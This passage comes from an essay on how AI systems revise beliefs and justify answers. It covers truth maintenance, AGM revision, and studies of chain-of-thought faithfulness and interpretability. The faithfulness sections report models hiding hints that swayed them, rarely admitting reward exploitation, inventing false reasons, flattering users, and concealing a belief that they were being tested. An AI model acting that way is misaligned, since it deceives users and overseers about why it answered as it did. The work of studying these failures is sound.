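Without the second test, step 4 has nothing to start from. The claim's only other justification is the neighbour's well, which has no label because it depends on the claim. All three nodes therefore go out. A program that checked the nodes one at a time might have kept both wells in, each supported by the other. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every node's support to be well-founded, meaning free of such circles.

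A claim may still be true after its node goes out. The opposite claim, "The well is over the limit", has its own node, which is also out, so the system should tell the farmer that nobody knows whether the well is over the limit.

The revised conclusions are correct only if the recorded reasons are correct. The county web page copied the first report, so its entry should have "the first reading is right" in the middle column, so that withdrawing the report also withdraws the page. If the problem solver had entered the page as an independent source, the system would keep the claim even though the evidence for it had been withdrawn.

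The system handles contradictions less well. Suppose the second laboratory had found 14 mg/L and the problem solver marked the two readings as contradictory. The program would trace the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, here that neither report is faulty, and pick one to give up. It might then record that the first report is faulty and give the second report as the reason. That would restore consistency, but it wouldn't tell a farmer why the program rejected the first report rather than the second.

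### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

One of de Kleer's programs looked for faults in electronic circuits by comparing predictions that rested on incompatible assumptions about which parts were working. Doyle's system allowed only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which made such comparisons very difficult. It could also use a surprising amount of computation relabelling statements, switching the same one between "in" and "out" many times before the contradictions were gone.

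De Kleer's assumption-based system labels each node with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He calls such a set an environment. Suppose the well case has three assumptions: F, the first report is sound; S, the second report is sound; and U, nothing has changed the water since sampling. Leaving out the neighbour's well, the label of the claim is:

{F, U}, {S, U}

The program computes a label from the justifications. For each justification, it merges one environment from each premise's label, in every possible combination. It then discards any environment that leads to a contradiction, and any that contains a smaller one and so includes assumptions that aren't needed.

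A withdrawal no longer requires any relabelling. Without F, the system assumes only S and U, and the claim still holds because its label contains {S, U}. If there had been no second test, the label would have contained only {F, U}, and the claim would no longer hold. If the laboratory later reinstates its report, the system adds F back and recovers every conclusion that depended on it without repeating any inferences, which is useful when each inference requires a call to a language model.

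The label also shows what would defeat the claim. U appears in both environments, so a flood after sampling would defeat it no matter how many laboratories had tested the water beforehand.

Labels can also make it clearer whether two tests are independent. Suppose both laboratories had tested water from one bottle. Their results then share a fourth assumption, B, that the bottle came from this well:

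{F, B, U}, {S, B, U}

If the first laboratory withdraws its report because of a faulty instrument, the system retracts only F, and the second test still supports the claim. If the laboratory withdraws it because someone filled the bottle at the neighbour's well, the system also retracts B, and the claim loses its support. Whether the second test counts as independent therefore depends on what went wrong with the first, so the system needs to record the reason for each withdrawal.

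A contradiction rules out only a particular combination of assumptions. If a third laboratory reports 14 mg/L from a sample taken the same week, and T is the assumption that its report is sound, the well is over the limit under {T, U}. The program records that F, T and U can't all be true, and that S, T and U can't all be true either. It can then show the farmer both conclusions, with the assumptions behind each.

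The drawback is that n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets, which is over a billion for 30 assumptions. Storing only the smallest environments avoids most of this growth, but labels can still become very long. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each has two independent sources, its label contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, environments. De Kleer says that his system suits tasks that need most of the solutions, and that making it look for just one takes extra work.

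### Contraction and revision

The AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, sets out conditions for changing beliefs rationally. It distinguishes contraction, in which a reasoner gives up a belief without accepting its opposite, from revision, in which the reasoner accepts new information and gives up whatever conflicts with it. The withdrawn report calls for contraction, whereas a corrected figure of 14 mg/L from the laboratory would call for revision.

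One operation can define the other, as *Dynamics of Beliefs* notes, through a formula known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise a set of beliefs K by a new statement p, the system first contracts K by the negation of p, then adds p and its consequences. When the corrected figure shows that the well is over the limit, the system gives up the belief that it is not, then adds that it is. When a figure is only withdrawn, the system has nothing to add and should only contract, so telling the farmer that the water is over the limit would be a mistaken revision.

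According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the AGM model represents beliefs as a set containing everything that follows from its members. Such a set doesn't show which beliefs were derived from which others. Suppose the first report was the only evidence about the well. Removing "the well is at 6 mg/L" while changing as little as possible could leave "the well is within the limit" in place, since the level might be 5 or 7.

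Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, discusses this as the difference between the foundations and coherence approaches. On the foundations approach, an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it has to drop the claim about the well. On the coherence approach, the agent may keep a belief that fits with the rest. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* shows that the two are mathematically equivalent, so a designer probably loses nothing in principle by choosing either. But a system that has to justify itself needs to record its reasons, because it can't defend a claim to the farmer if the claim merely fits with its other beliefs.

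The AGM model also has a much-disputed condition called recovery, under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose the system gives up "the well is within the limit", and with it the figure of 6 mg/L. A county official then tells the farmer that the well is within the limit, without giving a figure. Under recovery, the system would again believe the 6 mg/L figure, although the only report of it is still withdrawn. According to the encyclopedia entry, recovery fails in models that store a belief base, a set of beliefs without their consequences, so in this respect a belief base is closer to what the farmer needs.

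### What language models do when a reason is withdrawn

A language model in conversation has no separate record of this kind. The text it reads still contains both the withdrawn report and the model's earlier answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how well ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters handle such withdrawals.

In the simplest task, Priority, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one problem, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other problems, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

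All ten models got every initial question right. After a reason was withdrawn, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with and without brief written reasoning before the second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
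|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI (keeping track of events) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Priority is the cleanest test of revision because the models had no trouble with the question itself. On ProofWriter, they were wrong almost half the time before any reason was withdrawn, so their later scores reflect both poor revision and poor logic. The bias against keeping an answer isn't universal, since direct answers on bAbI were less accurate when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same.

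Some of the written reasoning shows that after the user withdrew one candidate's priority, a model sometimes excluded that candidate altogether and compared only the other two. It treated the loss of a reason for the candidate as a reason against them. In the well case, a model that made this error might drop the claim when the first laboratory withdrew its report, even though the second laboratory's result was still available.

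Telling the models to reconsider helped little. In tests on five of them, an instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by 3.2 percentage points on average, while a general reminder to be accurate raised it by 1.4. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, helped much more when the examples came from the task being tested, raising the same measure by 31.5 to 53.2 points depending on the task. But training on the Priority task added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the pattern of one exercise more than the general skill.

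These results don't establish how frontier models behave. The tested models are small and mostly old, and the 46.7% figure is for answers given without reasoning, whereas the leading models usually reason at length. Even brief reasoning recovered about half of the loss on Priority. Small models don't always fail, either. In the test before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was right 91.1% of the time when the answer should stay and 96.8% when it should change, while the larger Qwen3-14B kept only 17.1% of the answers it should have kept. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model, solved most of the ArgGYM problems about updates, though those use formal notation.

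On the other hand, the withdrawals here were as plain as they could be. In a real conversation the farmer might mention the laboratory's letter in passing, twenty messages after the system used the report. Someone would have to test frontier models on cases like that. (Giving way because a user keeps objecting is a different failure, since no reason has changed.)

### Keeping the record outside the model

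An alternative is to let the model supply statements and reasons while an ordinary program keeps track of them. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues published in 2021, stored a model's yes-or-no answers to simple questions about animals and plants. A solver changed answers that violated given constraints, such as that every bird is an animal, and the program included relevant stored answers when it asked the model new questions. A 2023 successor, REFLEX, had the model generate its own reasons for and against each possible answer to science questions and used a solver to find the most consistent set of beliefs. It reduced contradictions without reducing accuracy. Both systems mainly repaired contradictions among a model's own beliefs, and neither was designed for cases where a source withdraws its report.

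*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applies a similar idea to related questions about one set of premises. Its benchmark has 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access rules. For each question, the model labels a statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them or unknown. It then writes its answer as a commitment in logic, and a solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a conflicting group and the model proposes a repair.

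Across five models, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 0.52 to 0.91 on average, and accuracy on single questions from 0.77 to 0.81. Answering took 1.44 to 1.58 times as long. By comparison, asking each question 20 times and taking the majority answer took at least 2.55 times as long and left the share at 0.63 or below. The translation into logic was right about 93% of the time.

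In the well example, however, this check would miss the most important mistake. Suppose the report is withdrawn, there is no second test, and the model still answers that the premises entail "the well is within the limit". The solver accepts this answer because nothing in the premises contradicts it. Doyle's system instead checks for missing support. The repair rule is also questionable, because it favours earlier answers. If the model first says that the sample dates from after the flood, and on a closer reading says that it dates from before, the rule favours changing the second answer.

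*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a program for debates between models on questions without settled answers. CHAL records what supports each claim. It represents each model's position as a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims with strengths from 0 to 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. Retracting an item sets its strength to 0, and the program then rechecks everything that depends on it.

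But the rule ignores retracted items when selecting the weakest one. Suppose the claim about the well depends on the report, at 0.6, and on the assumption that the water hasn't changed, at 0.9. The claim's strength can be at most 0.6. Retracting the report raises that limit to 0.9, even though the claim has lost its only evidence. The graph doesn't distinguish premises that a claim needs together from alternatives that could each support it. Doyle's separate justifications and de Kleer's separate environments make this distinction, which a program needs to tell whether a claim should survive a withdrawal.

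In *ARGUS*, Xiao and Li (2026) turn the explanation a language model gives for its own answer into a Dung framework. When new evidence undermines the explanation, their program searches for the edits that change the framework least while giving a chosen argument the desired status, such as "accepted". They prove that these repairs satisfy a version of the AGM conditions. Under grounded semantics, the time needed to decide whether a repair exists within a given limit on change grows polynomially with the size of the framework. Under preferred semantics the problem is NP-complete, which means that no fast method is known for every case, so the program can restrict its search to the part of the framework near the chosen argument.

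Xiao and Li tested ARGUS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. ARGUS improved faithfulness by 10.3% and contestability by 14.5% compared with the best of the other argumentation methods. These are relative gains, so 10.3% would raise a score of 50 to about 55. ARGUS also needed fewer edits than any other method that can repair explanations.

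The repair with the lowest penalty may not be the right one. If the desired status is "accepted", the lowest-penalty way to save the claim about the well could be to delete the argument that the first report is faulty. Users of such a tool should therefore work out the claim's status from the evidence first, and set a very high penalty for deleting anything that came from outside the system. Repairing the explanation makes sense when the second test supports the claim but the text still cites the first.

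Even if the record correctly shows that the laboratory's report was withdrawn, the model may use the figure of 6 mg/L again in its next answer if the report stays in the conversation. The program could build each prompt only from statements that are currently in, but it would also have to find the older summaries and messages that repeat the figure. It can do that only if it recorded that they depended on the report when the model wrote them.

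## Whether the stated reasons are the ones the system used

Recording what depends on the laboratory's report is useful only if the system based its answer on the report. The agreeable program would have given the same answer without the report but would still record it as the reason, so its record would look identical to that of a system that had used the report.

### When faithfulness matters

Faithfulness makes no difference to a conclusion that the reader can check completely. Once Lean's kernel has correctly accepted a proof, the theorem holds whether the model found the proof by careful reasoning, by luck or by copying it. Likewise, the reader can check the comparison between 6 and 10 without knowing how the system made it.

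Whether the stated reasons are the ones the system used matters when someone has to weigh evidence. Suppose the system concludes that a dated log entry outweighs a farmer's memory of dry ground. The farmer can read the log, but no rule fixes how much the entry should count against the memory, so the farmer is partly relying on the system's judgement. If the system sided with the log because the farmer seemed to hope for good news, the farmer has no reason to trust that judgement. The farmer also relies on the system to mention contrary evidence. A system that tries to please the farmer might leave out a second report of 14 mg/L that it found, and the farmer could not tell this from the reasons it gave.

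Suppose the farmer can't open the report and has only the system's answer. If the system reads reports correctly 95% of the time, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 19. The agreeable program would have given this farmer the same answer whether or not it was true, so its answer has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence. But if the farmer can open the report, the figure of 6 mg/L supports the conclusion whichever program cited it. So faithfulness matters to the extent that readers rely on the system rather than on reasons they can check.

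### Planted hints

Early tests added something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They added a suggested answer from a supposed expert, or arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. When these changes steered models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' traces gave other reasons for those answers.

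Chen and colleagues extended the method in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as the user's own opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. In a further test, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

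Some models have higher rates. *Lie to Me* repeats the design with 498 questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the influence was the user's opinion, as with the agreeable program, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. An earlier paper, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention such cues more often than ordinary models do. The exact rates depend on how the responses are scored, however. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

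### Edited traces

Another kind of test is to change the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer evidently depended on the contents of the trace.

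Lanham and colleagues also cut traces short at different points. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean that it affected the answer more often.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cutting the trace | Score for adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
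| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. But a trace can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Someone who sees at once that 6 is less than 10 might still write out the comparison, and it would correctly describe their reason. Lanham and colleagues accept this point, which also affects how to read their finding that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, since a more capable model may need the trace less.

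"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" also tests two other ways a trace might mislead. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't just using the extra text as time for hidden computation. Rewording the trace made little difference either, which suggests the model hadn't encoded information in its choice of words. These results are for one model from 2023, and hidden computation is a greater concern with current models.

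Breaking a question into subquestions can make the answer depend more on the written steps. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting decomposed reasoning changed models' answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary reasoning trace did. A system for the well could ask separately what level the report gives and when someone filled the bottle, then draw its conclusion from the two answers.

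In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted reasons into the reasoning traces of three open-weight models and then asked the models about them. Each of the 50 questions asked for a list of five items, one of which the models normally included over 99% of the time, such as Einstein in a list of the greatest scientists of the 20th century. For that question, the inserted text gave either a plausible reason to leave Einstein out (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or an extreme one (he was human and the model hated humans).

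The models now included the expected item only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models disclosed the plausible reason in 14% to 71% of their replies and the extreme one in 1% to 18%. Otherwise they usually made up another reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

These models' explanations left out a reason that their traces contained, which is a warning about asking a system to explain itself afterwards. The low rates for the extreme reason are weaker evidence about normal use, because text that researchers insert may not work like reasoning that the model wrote, and because training discourages models from expressing hatred of humans.

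### Whether a trace is an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, concluded from such evidence that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A readable trace can differ from the computation that produced the answer, and researchers can study that computation directly without relying on a trace. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (November 2026) restated the argument under the same title. They recommend that anyone who treats a trace as an explanation verify it separately, using methods suited to the decision, and report the results. They still support using traces for communication and for monitoring models.

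Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete accounts as false ones, even though no short text can describe everything in a large computation. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Letting models generate more text also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

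They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it. For example, the farmer's evident hope might lead a system to write down three reasons to trust the log, and those reasons might then determine its answer. The trace would correctly show how the reasons led to the answer but omit why the system looked only for reasons on one side.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make the stated reasons false. But an incomplete account can mislead a reader who has to rely on the system's judgement. The farmer would want to know about the one-sided search even if every reason in the trace had influenced the answer.

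### Whether explanations help predict a model's answers

Another drawback of hint tests is that they work only if the hint changes the answer, and stronger models are harder to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

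In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model, the predictor, then sees a second patient who differs in one or two details and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues define the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

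If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, meaning that they removed about 27% of the predictor's errors. This is a net figure, since explanations may correct some predictions and spoil others. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no net benefit, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. They took the altered questions mostly from real records, to keep the combinations of details realistic, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results also held for reasoning traces. Averaged by subject, the gain was highest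 for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
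| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations consistently helped predictors more than an outside model's did, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outsider can't get from its questions and answers. Part of the advantage could come from access to the reasoning trace, but the Gemma models don't produce one and still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points. The effect seems real but small. Outside explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have supplied most of the information that helped the predictors.

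The averages also hide cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Random variation between answers could explain some such reversals, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that for two of the models it accounts for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

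### Asking the model what would change its answer

A system can also explain its answer by describing a change that would reverse it. The comparing program might answer, "If the report gave 11 mg/L instead of 6, I would conclude that the well is over the limit." This is a counterfactual self-explanation, and it is easy to test by changing the report and asking again. The agreeable program could give the same explanation, but if the farmer hoped for good news, it would fail the test by still saying that the well is under the limit.

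Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this kind of test on ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model first classified a text, such as a film review as positive or negative. It then tried to change its own classification by editing the text as little as possible, and finally classified the edited version. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as important.

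Prompting the models to identify the key reasons before editing made their explanations look better than they were. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits became smaller and closer to the words people had marked, but the models' classifications changed less often. A prompt that asks for neatly labelled premises could have the same effect on structured justifications.

Passing this test shows that a model can find a change that reverses the answer, but not that it can locate the boundary. Changing 6 mg/L to 600 would also reverse the comparing program's answer, though it adds only two characters. Testing 9 and 11 would tell the farmer more about where the boundary is.

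Kalyvas and colleagues test whether a model can find an edit that changes its answer, while Lanham and colleagues test how much the answer depends on the trace. A capable model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so the finding that larger models do better here need not conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that they are less faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, also found that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially. Anyone who claims that a system is faithful should therefore name the test the system passed.

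### People as predictors

Other language models made the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study, but Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

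That is a gain of only about 0.05 on Mayne and colleagues' measure, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The confidence figures also need caution, because everyone saw the explanation on a second look at the question, and a second look might raise confidence anyway. Language models acting as judges on a larger set of questions gained much more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. Gains measured with models may therefore overstate how much explanations help people.

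People best predicted the model's answer to a new question when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to it. Sometimes the explanation misled them. One participant reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, since the detail that impressed the reader didn't determine the model's answer.

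### Why prediction doesn't identify the cause

An explanation can help people predict a system's answers even if it is false. Suppose a program that tells people what they hope to hear answers questions about 100 wells, and every owner hopes the water is within the limit. The program tells all of them that it is, and each time it gives the laboratory's figure as its reason. The laboratory reports put 90 of the wells below the limit and 10 above it, so someone who believed the explanation would predict 90 of the 100 answers correctly.

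A predictor who doesn't see the explanations guesses that the answers depend partly on the age of the well, and gets 70 of the 100 answers right. With the explanations, the predictor follows the laboratory's figures and gets 90 right. The normalized gain is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, although the figures had no effect on any answer. The predictor's ten errors are on the ten wells where a mistake could do the most harm.

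Conversely, a faithful explanation may not improve prediction at all. The explanation from the program that compares the reading with the limit has a gain of 0, because anyone would guess that the program works that way.

To find the cause, a tester has to vary the possible causes separately. Besides changing the report, the tester could change what the farmer seems to want, for example by having the farmer mention a grant for replacing wells that exceed the limit.

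| Reading in the report | What the farmer hopes to hear | Comparing program | Agreeable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mg/L | Within the limit | Within | Within |
| 14 mg/L | Within the limit | Over | Within |
| 6 mg/L | Over the limit | Within | Over |
| 14 mg/L | Over the limit | Over | Over |

The programs differ only in the middle two rows, where the report and the farmer's hopes conflict. Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use, in which case both programs will look equally good. With a language model, the tester should ask each version several times, because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed.

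Changing one reason at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose the system relied on reports from two independent laboratories that found low levels. Removing either report should leave the system's answer the same, so a tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester also has to remove both at once, or check how the system's confidence changes.

These experiments can test only the causes that the tester thinks of. If an unusual phrase in the farmer's message affected the answer, the tester might never try changing that phrase.

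### Evidence from inside the model

According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model's written chain of reasoning would count as a kind of self-interpretation if its elements accurately reflected those of the model's internal reasoning. Checking this requires some way to examine the internal reasoning, which takes the form of activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

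*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and combining them gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its output described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was unfaithful to the model's computation, but it is still a good justification because anyone can use the school method to check the answer.

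The same paper compares two harder calculations. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the tracing confirmed that the model performed the step it wrote down. When another required the cosine of a large number, and the user suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards from the 4 to find a value for the cosine that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. Like the agreeable program, the model wrote a step that doesn't justify its answer. The examples show that both behaviors occur, but a few chosen prompts can't establish how often.

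In their experiment with inserted reasons, Hao and colleagues found that activation patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models made up other explanations. This suggests that the models were deliberately hiding their reasons, but doesn't establish it, because a pattern can be active without causing the behaviour.

Newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens (J-lens), translate activations at a model's intermediate layers into words, showing concepts the model represents before it produces any text. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) dates the lens to a paper that Anthropic published in early July. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that discards some of the noisiest data used to build the lens, and reports that in tests it more reliably found the intermediate results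 a model used in its reasoning. If "flood" appeared in the lens's output while a system answered the question about the well, that would be evidence that the system had represented the flood. To learn whether the flood affected the answer, a researcher would still have to suppress that concept and see whether the answer changed.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing whole descriptions of a model's activations. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation into text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers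 supported these findings with other methods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this training never requires the text to be accurate. It compares the problem to reasoning traces, where training rewards the right answer and people then assume that the steps are true. The objection is right about the training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves note doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could contain a false statement that still helps with reconstruction. But independent checks can provide the evidence of accuracy that the training doesn't, as they did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, so the descriptions are best treated as leads to investigate.

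Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to work that could soon improve safety. Translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift by the end of 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

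Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a trace could be accurate and still omit most of what determined the answer.

The farmer can't inspect a model's activations, and neither can an outside auditor unless the developer provides access or publishes the weights. But once an inspection suggests something, anyone can test it by changing the input and asking again. If a tool suggested that the system had represented the farmer's hope for good news, an auditor could remove the hopeful remark, ask about the well again, and see whether the system still gave more weight to the log than to the farmer's memory.

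## Testing a justification by questioning it

Even if an auditor finds that the farmer's hopes made no difference, the system may still have weighed the log badly against the farmer's memory. A new sample could show whether the well is within the limit, but not how much a handwritten date should count against a recollection of dry ground. Suppose the farmer also asks whether to tell a tenant about the doubtful test now, which might cause alarm for nothing, or wait for a new one. Reasonable people could disagree, so a tester can't simply mark the system's verdict right or wrong, but can still judge how well the system defends it when questioned.

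### What a good defence needs

The philosopher Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* provides the criteria most relevant here, which Allen (2013) discusses in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*. An argument is cogent if it meets three conditions:

- Acceptability: it is reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premises.
- Relevance: the truth of the premises would count in favour of the conclusion.
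- Good grounds: the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

"The water tastes fine" is irrelevant because nitrate has no taste, so it can't supply good grounds either. A ten-year-old laboratory report might be acceptable and relevant but still not be enough.

Acceptability depends on the audience. For Govier, a premise can be acceptable because it is common knowledge, is supported by a cogent argument, or rests on plausible testimony from a reliable witness about their own experience. The farmer's memory of dry ground could count as such testimony. Allen suggests that a theory could also require a good argument to have true premises, and treat acceptability as what makes an argument good for a particular audience. Under that theory, if the laboratory had swapped two bottles without anyone noticing, the argument would be good for the farmer but not good outright.

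A cogent argument can have a false conclusion, and two sides can have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, therefore holds that an arguer also has to deal with objections. Answering all of them could go on forever, so she asks for replies only to significant ones, which are those that would be fatal if correct or that the audience takes seriously. The arguer may rebut the objection or amend the original position.

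*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) brings such criteria together and divides argument quality into three kinds.

| Kind of quality | What it requires | In the well case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | The report and the log give enough reason to think the well is within the limit |
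| Dialectical | A contribution to settling the issue that the audience can accept, including replies to foreseeable objections | The system deals with the flood |
| Rhetorical | Success in persuading the audience | The farmer comes away convinced |

Rhetorical quality includes clarity, which helps people check an argument, but also emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. A test of justification should focus on logical and dialectical quality, since bad arguments can also be persuasive.

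### The questioning protocol

Henselmans and colleagues turned Govier's criteria into a test with four steps:

1. A model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification after it.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argument scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13 that suit moral questions. It then adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
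3. The original model answers the questions. These answers are its defence.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence.

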